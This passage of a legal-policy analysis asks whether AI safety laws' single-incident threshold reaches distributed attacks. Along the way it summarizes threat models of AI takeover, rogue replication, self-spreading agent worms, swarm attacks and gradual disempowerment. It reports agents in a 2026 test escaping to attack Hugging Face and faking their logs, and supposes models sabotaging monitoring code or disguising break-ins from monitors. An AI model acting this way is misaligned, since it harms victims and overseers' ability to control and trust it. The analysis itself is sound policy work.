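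The letters also contaminated a Senate office building, a large mail center in Washington and at least 25 other facilities connected to that center. Contamination that makes a building unusable is plausibly damage to property, so an attack with few casualties could still count if the damage exceeded $1 billion. The grouping problem would then be the same as for cyberattacks.

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious movement contaminated restaurant food with salmonella in The Dalles, Oregon. Török, Tauxe and colleagues investigated the outbreak in *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* by comparing what sick and healthy customers and employees had eaten. According to *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, 751 people fell ill and nobody died. At least 88 cases belonged to a first wave, from 9 to 18 September, and at least 586 to a second wave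 that lasted until 10 October. Investigators traced most of the infections to ten restaurants.

The meaning of "serious injury" matters more here than the grouping rule. Accounts of the outbreak usually report that 45 people went to the hospital. If only those patients count, even the whole plot falls six people short of the threshold. If all 751 illnesses count, and nearly all came from the ten restaurants, the average was about 75 per restaurant, so at least one restaurant would have passed the threshold on its own.

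The grouping rule would decide the result only under a definition of serious injury between these extremes. For example, if a third of the patients had been seriously injured, spread evenly among the restaurants, the plot would have seriously injured about 250 people in total but only 25 at each restaurant. Some patients were clearly in danger, including a pregnant woman who gave birth to a baby in septic shock. She and the baby barely survived. But a few days of stomach illness at home would probably not be a serious injury under any of the definitions in other laws.

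### Could the model's help be the incident?

The ten chemical releases described earlier, spread over two months and seriously injuring 12 people each, are probably too far apart to be one incident by themselves. But if the group behind them had a model's help, a lawyer could argue that this help was the incident and that all 120 injuries arose from it, as with an exploit that a gang uses on hundreds of companies.

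The text gives this argument some support. The harm must arise from a single incident involving a model providing expert-level assistance "in the creation or release" of a weapon. Unlike the cyberattack provision, which lists the attack itself as the model's conduct, this one lists assistance, which may end months before any release. If the incident has to include that assistance, and the model helped only with creation, the incident must begin before the first release. The releases that follow could then be consequences of one incident.

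The developer would answer that "involving" does not require the model's conduct to happen during the incident. A plane crash can involve a part that a factory made badly ten years earlier, even though the crash did not begin at the factory. Similarly, a release can involve a model that helped make the weapon. This is the more natural reading, because people would call the release an incident but would rarely call months of technical advice one.

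Treating the assistance as the incident could also combine largely unrelated attacks. If a second group stole some of the chemical and used it a year later, those injuries would count toward the same incident, even though the attackers and plan were different. A court would need some limit to avoid this result, and might hold that the theft broke the chain of causation.

How well the argument works depends on what the model helped with:

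| The model's help | What connects the ten releases | Strength of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| It helps make one batch, which the group uses each time | One physical source | Arguable |
| It teaches the group a method, and the group makes a new batch each time | The group's knowledge | Weak |
| It gives new help before each release | The group's plan | Very weak |

A single batch resembles the refinery in the *Abraham* case because all the harm comes from one physical source. Repeated help is harder to count as one incident. If the group consults the model before each of ten releases, the model's help is most naturally described as ten separate acts. A lawyer could call the consultations one continuous project, but a project is hard to distinguish from a "scheme", the word that California's legislature removed.

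A court would probably count each release as a separate incident even if all the releases came from one batch, though the single-batch case is close enough that a lawyer could argue they were one incident.

### What researchers say about repeated releases

Biosecurity researchers have long treated repeated attacks as a distinct danger. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, called the problem "reload" in *Catastrophic Bioterrorism* (2003). A group that can make a biological weapon once may be able to make more and attack again, while each attack leaves less medicine and fewer staff to respond to the next. Ten releases that strain the same hospitals could therefore do more harm than the same ten would in unconnected places, because supplies would already be short when later patients arrived.

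Repetition can also help defenders. Once doctors recognize the first attack, they know what to look for, and health officials can give preventive treatment sooner. But Jernigan and colleagues warned that early cases may mislead investigators if terrorists change how they expose people. They also expected that a larger number of contaminated letters would cause many more cases, partly by contaminating other mail.

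Some groups keep trying after they fail. Olson describes several attempts by Aum to use biological agents between 1990 and 1995, none of which caused reported injuries. Adding up the reported injuries from those attempts would still give zero, but each attempt was another chance for a release to succeed.

Even if every release counts as a separate incident, the chance that at least one passes the casualty threshold matters to a developer. If each release has a probability p of passing the threshold on its own, and the releases are independent, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for n releases. With a 5 percent probability each time, it is about 40 percent for ten releases. Real attacks are not independent, since a group may learn from its failures or the police may catch it after the first attempt, but the calculation still shows why a developer should not assess only one attempt.

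The number of groups able to attempt a release also affects the risk. California's expert working group, quoted in a State Senate press release, found growing evidence that AI models contribute to weapons risks from novices. If a model enables more people to attempt a release, its developer has to consider more possible releases, any one of which could pass the threshold on its own.

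## Do safety researchers' main threat models involve many small attacks?

Some do, mainly in cybersecurity. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, and by what steps. In researchers' models of AI takeover and mass-casualty weapons, most of the harm usually comes from one decisive event, which the single-incident requirement covers. In models of cybercrime, the harm more often comes from many attacks, which the requirement may not cover. Researchers also describe slow harm that involves no attack. The AI laws would exclude most of that even if they allowed harm from separate incidents to be added together.

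### What developers count as severe harm

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a framework for managing severe risks, and they measure severity in different ways.

OpenAI's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It does not limit the number of incidents involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws such as SB 53, has much lower thresholds and includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". When OpenAI (2026) published this second framework in May 2026, it described the older *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

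The compliance document introduces the single-incident figures with the word "including", so they are only an example of severe harm. OpenAI also considers the number of attacks when it rates a model's cyber capabilities. Examples for its lowest tier include coordinated campaigns against several organizations. A model reaches the middle tier if it removes bottlenecks to "scaling cyber operations", and one example is a model that can increase the volume of existing attacks.

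Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and addresses SB 53's definition in a separate document. The policy's thresholds for weapons depend on what one person or team could do. For known chemical and biological weapons, the test is whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training. For new ones, it is whether a well-funded team could produce a weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. Ten teams that each killed 40 people would not obviously meet either test. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its thresholds in February 2026.

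Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the test for misuse is whether a model would lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm normally means the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, so many small attacks could count. But Google gives no figure for "severe", and its cyber threshold refers to help with "high impact cyber attacks", which may exclude small ones. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, which applies to weapons and misaligned AI systems but not to cyberattacks.

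| Framework | Severe harm | What the company measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own policy | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | A total, with no rule on incidents |
| OpenAI, legal compliance | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property loss | Harm per incident, as one example |
| Anthropic | Existential threats or global destabilization | For weapons, what a person or team could do |
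| Google | "Severe scale", with no figure | Expected harm |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes all three companies, treats the choice between these measures as unsettled in its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A model might give a little help to many novices, who together overwhelm defenders, or it might help one actor carry out one very large attack. The group calls it an open question how to define the model's contribution in each case.

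Meta, another member, has gone furthest toward counting small attacks. One of its cyber thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum reproduces, is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations via scaled long form fraud and scams". This threshold has no minimum loss per victim and does not require a single operator, so a large number of small thefts could meet it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review by more than 100 experts, sorts risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. The malicious uses range from biological weapons to scams and blackmail. According to the report, smaller crimes such as scams and blackmail are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. A developer would therefore have trouble totaling such crimes.

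### One decisive event

The best-known threat model of this kind is an AI takeover. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls it "sudden loss of control" and summarizes the usual argument:

1. An AI system improves itself, or its successors, until it is far more capable than people.
2. Its goals differ from those of its makers.
3. It seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal.
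4. It acts before anyone can stop it, for example with biological weapons and drones.

Chin notes that people who make this argument rarely specify the physical steps, and that some readers may find the example unrealistic. A model that escaped its developer's control and killed thousands of people in one attack would meet the statutory definition, including its single-incident requirement.

The statutory threshold of 51 deaths or serious injuries is very low by the standards of this research. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 percent of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people.

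Many small acts may also lead to one decisive event. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems whose sabotage could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Suppose a model hides flaws in 200 monitoring programs over a year. None of the flaws costs anyone money, so their combined statutory harm is zero. But the law also covers foreseeable future incidents, and the hidden flaws make one more likely, so a developer would have to consider them. The single-incident requirement restricts how the final harm may arise, but any number of steps may lead to it.

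A loss of control doesn't always lead to a takeover. Linford reports in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (2026) that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including a July breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A researcher might study incidents like these mainly as warnings of something larger. But if 80 such incidents each destroyed $20 million of property, the total would be $1.6 billion, and the single-incident requirement could still keep each one below the threshold.

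Research on biological weapons usually starts from a single release too, because one outbreak can spread to many people. Anterola and colleagues divide such an attack into six stages: planning, obtaining the material, enhancing it, preparing it for use, releasing it and evading safeguards. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its probability is the product of the six:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

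If each stage has a 50 percent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 1.6 percent chance. A model that made the planning stage certain to succeed would only double that, to about 3.1 percent, because laboratory work and delivery would still be difficult. Anterola and colleagues add that an attacker often has several ways to get the material or release it, so a calculation that assumes only one will underestimate the chance of success. They concluded that the evidence was too thin to quantify the overall risk.

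### Coordinated campaigns

According to the Frontier Model Forum, threat models for cyberattacks have two main parts. AI may let unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks, and it may carry out whole attacks without people. Human attackers can work on only so many targets at once, but autonomous agents could attack many simultaneously and without rest, and might overwhelm defenders. The number of attacks is therefore part of the danger in this model.

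Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, explain how one operator could profit from attacking many small targets. When finding a software flaw takes weeks of expert work, criminals look for flaws in products with millions of users. A language model can instead find thousands of easier flaws in products with thousands of users each. It can also read the data it steals and tailor its demand to each victim. In a test on Enron's published emails, a model found evidence of an executive's affair that a criminal could have used for blackmail.

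A simple calculation shows why this could reduce the average loss while increasing the total. An attack is worth making if the chance of success times the payoff exceeds its cost:

p × v > c

Suppose a criminal has a 10 percent chance of extorting $20,000 from a small company, so each attempt earns $2,000 on average. Nobody will bother if an attempt takes $5,000 of skilled labor, but if an agent can do it for $50, every such company becomes a worthwhile target. Extorting more than $1 billion this way would take more than 50,000 successful attacks, and agents would make that many practical.

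These attacks would also be harder to group as one incident, because the victims would use different software, receive different threats and lose money on different days. Only the operator and the plan would connect the attacks, which is probably not enough to group them.

The economic argument has limits. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely. Criminals must also launder what they steal, and companies can use AI to find and repair flaws. Even so, some of the 2026 campaigns reached hundreds or thousands of organizations.

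**Self-spreading agents** start with one attack and multiply it. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a message that made AI email assistants leak data and copy the message into emails to other assistants. *Agent Smith* (Gu et al., 2024) describes a simulation of up to a million agents talking in pairs, in which one agent was given a doctored image. The image spread exponentially and made the agents that received it behave harmfully. Both were laboratory tests with no human defenders, so they show how infection could spread but not how far it would get.

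An infection of this kind is easier to count as one incident than 50,000 separate extortions are, because one release causes everything that follows. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), from METR, an organization that tests AI systems, describes a slower scenario that is harder to classify. In it, AI agents escape human control or run on stolen copies of a model. They earn money, perhaps through scams, and spend it on computers to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to this on a large scale. A group of escaped agents could fund itself through thousands of small thefts for months. It is uncertain whether those thefts would count as one incident, as with the escaped model that attacks hospitals for months.

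*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes three ways that interactions among many AI agents can go wrong: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate against people's interests. It also warns of swarm attacks, in which many agents each do a small part of the work. Defenses that look for one powerful attacker may miss these attacks. An attacker can also divide a task among several companies' models so that no model receives a request that looks dangerous.

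A swarm attack that does a billion dollars of damage in one night could still be a single incident. The developers might instead dispute whether their models contributed materially. If an attacker used models from ten companies and each did a tenth of the work, each company could argue that the attack would have succeeded without its model. A court would probably find that a tenth of the work is a material contribution, but it might not say the same of a model that only translated a few emails.

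Chin's classification compares risks on seven dimensions, such as intent and type of cause, but the number of attacks is not one of them. It puts cyberattacks in the "single-agent" category, meaning that the harm has one identifiable source. That category includes both an operator who robs 400 hospitals and one who destroys a power grid.

### Diffuse harm

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a slow failure in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). AI systems are good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as sales or reported crimes, but what people actually want is harder to measure. A police department that uses AI to reduce reported crime might end up with a system that discourages victims from reporting it. At first, people notice such problems and correct the measure. As AI systems run more of the economy and become harder to understand, the corrections stop working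 and people gradually lose the ability to steer society.

No step in this process requires killing anyone or destroying property. Researchers have evidence for the first step, since AI systems already find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. Grey and Segerie call this specification gaming. The later steps are much more speculative. Companies and voters often discover that a measure has failed, and better AI may help them keep doing so.

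Christiano also described a faster ending. Some AI systems may learn to seek influence while appearing useful. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes a few of them to fail, the disruption makes others fail, and people cannot regain control. This cascade could be sudden enough to count as one incident, but it would probably involve many companies' models. The law would cover a company's risk only if its own frontier model contributed materially and did something on the statutory list.

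The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a similar distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A "decisive" risk is an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller, connected disruptions, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, economic damage and lost rights. Each one weakens society's ability to cope with the next. Eventually a shock that society could once have survived causes a collapse.

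Suppose a country starts with 100 units of capacity to absorb shocks. Each year it loses 5 units to new disruptions and recovers 3, so after 40 years it has 20 units left. A crisis that takes 25 units would have been manageable at the start, but now it causes a collapse. Someone who studied only that crisis would miss most of the cause, which was the accumulated damage from yearly disruptions that were not catastrophic individually.

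The result depends on the rate of recovery. If the country recovered 5 units a year, it would never decline. Societies often strengthen their defenses after a shock, which is a good reason to doubt that damage must accumulate. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is also hard to test, because no single event would confirm or refute it.

Chin offers the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a partial precedent. After automated trading had spread through American markets for years, a single large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading programs. Share indexes fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. The fall briefly erased almost $1 trillion of market value. The crash shows that gradual changes can make a sudden failure possible, though the quick recovery supports the case for resilience. The crash would not meet the AI laws' threshold, because those laws do not count lost equity value as property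 damage.

Gradual disempowerment is the most detailed account of a slow loss of human control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI systems do more of this work, because they are cheaper or better.
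2. Institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.
3. The institutions that gain from AI use their wealth and influence to change laws and culture in their favor.
4. People can no longer reverse the change, and may eventually be unable to meet basic needs.

This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. For example, a company that replaces its staff with AI may be using the system as its developer intended.

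Critics can reply that people do not need to be useful to keep power. Retired people have little economic role in many countries, yet they vote, own property and receive pensions. Citizens could own shares in AI companies, tax their profits and use AI advisers to protect their own interests. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the institutions that would enforce those rights face the same pressures. That is plausible but not conclusive, since an institution can be under pressure for a long time without giving way. Chin adds that developers cannot easily prevent the problem at its source, because the abilities that let AI replace workers are the ones people want.

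Some diffuse harm is easier to measure. Hammond and colleagues discuss pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German gas stations and found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. Americans buy more than 130 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so one extra cent per gallon would cost them more than $1 billion. But charging a high price is not theft, extortion or a cyberattack, so the money would not count however the sales were grouped.

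### Expected harm as a measure

A developer can compare frequent small losses with rare large ones by calculating expected harm. Anterola and colleagues propose this measure in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the July 2026 paper in which they try to make companies' risk thresholds comparable. For each kind of attack, they multiply three numbers:

expected harm = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm per success. They calculate the result with and without AI for each kind of attack, then add up the differences.

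Two very different risks can have the same expected harm. In this example, the small thefts are independent of one another:

| | Many small thefts | One large attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 40 percent | 2 percent |
| Loss from each success | $3 million | $60 billion |
| Expected loss | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Chance that the year's total exceeds $1 billion | More than 99.99 percent | 2 percent |
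| Chance that any one attack exceeds $1 billion | None | 2 percent |

A developer that used expected harm would weigh both risks equally, but one that counted each attack as its own incident would consider the 2 percent chance of one huge loss and ignore the near-certain loss of more than $1 billion to thefts. Even if one operator committed all the thefts, they would probably be too spread out over the year to count as a single incident.

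When Anterola and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks, most of the expected harm came from small attacks. They estimated the harm from public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. They put the added harm at about $67.9 billion a year. Low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing, fraudulent business emails and common malware accounted for about $49.7 billion of this, or 73 percent, and more skilled attackers accounted for the remaining $18.3 billion.

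This is weak evidence that small attacks are the larger danger. The researchers chose how to divide existing cybercrime among the kinds of attack so that the total would match a published estimate of $500 billion a year. They describe the large share for low-skill crime as a modelling choice, not a finding. They also held the average loss from a successful attack fixed, so in their calculation AI can make attacks more frequent and more likely to succeed, but not larger. That assumption excludes the possibility that AI mainly helps with rare, enormous attacks.

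The total is uncertain as well. It is proportional to the $500 billion estimate, and the wide range around that estimate puts the added harm between about $14 billion and $136 billion. The main calculation also leaves out the benefits of AI for defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to about $30.7 billion.

Even the lowest of these figures is well above $1 billion, but a public release would not necessarily meet the statutory definition. Anterola and colleagues note that most of the harm in their estimate comes from events that are each far below the threshold.

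The expected harm formula also adds up the harm from every attacker who uses the model, whether or not their attacks are related. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to release a model, since the release affects all of these attackers. As a rule for what counts as a single incident, it would be much broader than grouping only the attacks in one operator's campaign.

### What adding related attacks together would change

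If the laws still had the July 2025 wording, "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", they would cover more of the cyber threat models but very little diffuse harm. The table assumes that total harm exceeds the threshold and, for the attacks, that the models' conduct is on the statutory list.

| Threat model | Under the current wording | If attacks under one plan counted together |
|---|---|---|
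| One decisive event | Clearly covered | Covered |
| Self-spreading agents, within days | Probably covered | Covered |
| One operator's separate attacks in one night | Probably covered | Covered |
| One operator's separate attacks over months | Probably omitted | Covered |
| Escaped agents that steal for months | Uncertain | Probably covered |
| Unrelated criminals who use the same model | Omitted | Omitted |
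| Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment | Omitted until a decisive event | Omitted until a decisive event |

The claim that the single-incident requirement excludes researchers' central concerns is therefore right about an important part of cyber risk but mostly wrong about other threats. Takeover and weapons scenarios generally meet the requirement. Gradual disempowerment falls outside the laws for more basic reasons. It involves no attacks whose harms could be added together, and the laws don't list replacing workers or winning political influence as covered conduct. Legislators who wanted to cover it would need to change the definition of harm rather than broaden the definition of an incident.

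Accumulative risk is partly an exception, because it can end in a sudden crisis. If a frontier model caused that crisis by attacking a weakened power grid without human oversight, the deaths could count as one incident. The years of damage that weakened the grid would not add to that incident's total, but they could help show that the danger was foreseeable.

Adding related attacks together would also miss much of the low-skill crime in Anterola and colleagues' estimate, unless a few large operators committed it. If 10,000 unconnected scammers each stole $5 million in a year, they would take $50 billion in total. A rule that combined each scammer's thefts would produce 10,000 totals of $5 million, all far below the threshold.

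## Which legal duties would still reach a distributed campaign?

Whether the single-incident requirement excludes a campaign depends on the duty. Before any harm occurs, a developer must plan for what its model could do, and one plausible attack above the threshold triggers most of the planning duties. After harm occurs, the developer must report it only if the attacks count as one incident or fit another category of reportable incident. A slow campaign of thefts could therefore total more than $1 billion without California's or New York's law requiring the developer to report it.

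### Duties that look ahead and duties that look back

A forward-looking duty concerns harm that could happen, and a backward-looking duty concerns harm that has happened. Let M be the largest total that any single incident causes, and T the threshold. The two tests are then:

- looking ahead: M(s) > T for at least one plausible scenario s
- looking back: M(a) > T for the attacks a that actually took place

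If AI agents rob 400 hospitals over 40 weeks, the attacks probably do not count as one incident. But the same agents might be able to rob all 400 in one night, which probably would count. Because of that possibility, the model's developer would have a catastrophic risk to manage even if every real criminal worked slowly.

The forward-looking test can still depend on the grouping rule if a fast campaign isn't plausible. Suppose a developer limits each customer to five agents, and each break-in takes an agent six hours. One customer could then carry out 20 break-ins a day. If each caused $3 million in damage, the total would take 17 days to pass $1 billion. The developer could argue that its model poses a foreseeable risk of a billion-dollar campaign but not of a billion-dollar incident. It would need evidence that the limit works, since criminals can open many accounts.

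A duty to manage the fast campaign also doesn't guarantee protection against the slow one. An alarm triggered when a customer attacks 50 organizations in a day would stop the overnight campaign but would never go off for an operator who attacks ten a week.

| Duty | Does the grouping of actual attacks matter? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Usually not | One plausible incident above the threshold is enough |
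| Transparency report for a new model | Usually not | It summarizes assessments of future risk |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Usually not | They concern future harm |
| Report of harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | The harm must arise from one incident |
| Report of stolen weights or loss of control | No | There is no mass-harm threshold |
| Report of a model that deceives its developer | No | The test is increased risk, not harm |
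| Whistleblower protection | Usually not | A reasonable belief is enough |
| Federal emergency order | Not directly | The risk must be present or impending |

### Frameworks and transparency reports

A large frontier developer must publish a framework and follow it. The New York State Senate text lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the developer sets its risk thresholds, reduces the risks it finds, uses outside assessors and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer chooses the thresholds, so it may count a distributed campaign as one event in its own planning, although the law does not clearly require this.

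OpenAI and Meta have both chosen to look at more than the largest single attack. OpenAI's framework for complying with laws such as SB 53 mentions coordinated attacks on several organizations, and Meta's threshold for large-scale fraud does not require a single operator.

A developer's own promises can have legal force. In New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty if a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and California's law has a similar provision. If a developer promised to suspend any customer whose agents attacked several organizations, and then failed to do so, the attorney general would not have to prove that the attacks were one incident. The developer might object that the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks, so a promise about smaller harms is not part of the framework. That objection is weaker if the developer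 published the promise in the same document as those protocols and did not distinguish it from them.

A developer can also withdraw the promise. New York requires the developer to publish a material change within 30 days and justify it, but does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one.

Enforcement is difficult because outsiders cannot easily see whether a company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including some on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest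 model releases*, 2026). The accusation concerned missing documents, so it did not depend on whether any harm had occurred.

The transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model, and a large developer's report must summarize the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A past campaign is evidence for those assessments. If agents running on last year's model robbed 400 organizations in six weeks, this year's assessment should cover whether the new model could do it in a day. If the company knew of the thefts but wrote that its models could not carry out large-scale attacks without supervision, it might violate the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

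The U.S. House bill would add an annual outside audit of whether each large developer complies with its framework. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organization to assess whether they reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

The grouping rule could affect this comparison even when the model clearly poses some catastrophic risk. The assessor counts all the model's anticipated benefits, but if slow campaigns do not qualify as catastrophic risks, it leaves out the expected losses from them, however large. It could therefore approve a model that it would reject if it counted those losses.

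### Which incidents need no mass harm?

Only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, harm from a catastrophic risk, has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

| Event | California and New York | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changes or copies them | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Reportable without any injury |
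| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without any injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same |

One injury is enough to trigger the state rules on model weights and loss of control. If an escaped model attacked 400 hospitals over 40 weeks and one patient was hurt as a result, the developer would have to report the loss of control, whether or not the attacks counted as one incident.

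Even a dramatic theft of model weights can go unreported if no one is injured. A heading in San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* sums up California's rule as "no harm, no need to report". The rule on deception instead requires evidence that the risk of a future catastrophe has grown, for which one plausible incident above the threshold is again enough. It does not cover deception during a test designed to make the model deceive its developer.

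The deadlines also differ. California gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" the incident, according to Counsel Stack. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. The federal bill also has a 72-hour deadline based on reasonable belief. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to alert an authority such as the police.

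New York's wording is better suited to a campaign whose losses build gradually. Suppose a court counted the 40-week hospital campaign as one incident. Its losses would pass $1 billion in week 34, but the developer would see what its model did without seeing what each hospital lost. In New York, the logs and news reports might be enough to establish a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred, whereas in California a developer that never added up the losses could say it had not discovered one.

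The law's requirements are also unclear when harm stops just short of the threshold. Suppose agents attack hospitals in one night and police stop them after 300 thefts totaling $900 million. A lawyer could argue that a catastrophic risk materialized when the attack began, and that the $900 million is harm resulting from it. The more natural reading is that a risk of losing more than $1 billion materializes only when more than $1 billion is lost.

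### California's first public test of the reporting rule

The best evidence of how an agency applies these rules comes from OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in summer 2026. AI agents in an internal cybersecurity test got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's answers. About 1,200 agents found a message board agents were using to communicate, and 700 joined the attack (Mission Local).

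Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's incident reports, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

The attack probably fell below the catastrophe threshold because it did too little harm, not because it failed the single-incident requirement. It injured nobody, and there is no sign that it caused anything close to $1 billion in damage. The agents attacked one company over about two and a half days, which most people would call one incident. The federal bill would still have required OpenAI to report the loss of control.

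The incident was still arguably reportable in California. An outside investigation found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which resembles the deception the law covers. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests may not have applied. But the office may have thought that the deception did not show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Snow's remark at a hearing does not bind a court or settle how the office would count a campaign with many victims.

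### Following one campaign through the reporting rules

The earlier campaign of 400 thefts shows how the routes work together. Suppose the criminal has an ordinary account and steals a total of $1.2 billion over six weeks without injuring anyone.

The rule on harm from a catastrophic risk probably does not apply, because the agents' work took six weeks, which is a long time for one incident. The rule probably would apply if they did the same work in one night.

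The rule on weights does not apply either, because the criminal used the model through the developer's service. If he had stolen the weights and run the agents on his own computers, the California and New York rules would still apply only if someone was injured. The federal bill would require the developer to report the theft even if it did not know about the 400 robberies.

Whether there was a loss of control depends on what the agents did. If they robbed the organizations the criminal chose, they were under his control, although the developer would never have approved. Misuse by a customer fits the term poorly because the laws list "evading" control as something a model does, though a lawyer could argue that the developer lost control when the criminal got past its safeguards. The case for loss of control would be much stronger if the agents ignored the criminal's list and chose their own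 victims. In that case, only the federal bill would require a report, because nobody was hurt.

Under state law, the duty to report a model's deception is the most likely to reach a distributed campaign. Suppose the agents noticed the developer's monitoring and disguised their break-ins as routine security tests. The model would be deceiving its developer, and its success against 400 organizations would be good evidence that it could cause a larger disaster. The developer would have to report the deception in either state, even if each theft counted as a separate incident. If the criminal wrote the false explanations himself, the duty would probably not apply, because he, rather than the model, would be deceiving the developer.

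The 24-hour deadline does not apply to thefts that put no one in danger. Even if the victims were hospitals and patients were at risk, the deadline would apply only if the attacks already qualified as a critical safety incident.

Victims can also file reports themselves, because California and New York must let members of the public report critical safety incidents. The agencies may review those reports. If each of the 400 organizations described its own loss, an official might see a pattern that no single victim could. But a victim filling out the form has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a company that lost $3 million would have no good explanation by itself.

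Prosecutors and regulators can also act under other laws. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither law requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

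Under the Unfair Competition Law, counting events separately can increase a developer's penalty. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the more than 80 incidents in the complaint counted as one violation, each defendant would owe just over $200,000. The penalty could be much higher if a court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled.

### Employees who report a danger

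California's whistleblower rules protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists. Because it is an open question whether 400 coordinated thefts are one incident, an employee who thought they were could be protected even if a court later disagreed.

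A report about a danger of theft alone would be harder to defend, because stealing money from companies may not endanger public health or safety, even though the definition of catastrophic risk includes property loss. The employee would have a stronger case reporting a violation of the Act, such as a failure to follow the published framework.

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor the federal bill has a whistleblower section. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law by their employer, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. California's general protection, section 1102.5, covers employees who report violations of law. Neither state law has a single-incident requirement, but an employee who reported that customers were using a model for theft would still have to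 connect the report to a violation or danger that the statute covers.

### Emergency orders under the federal bill

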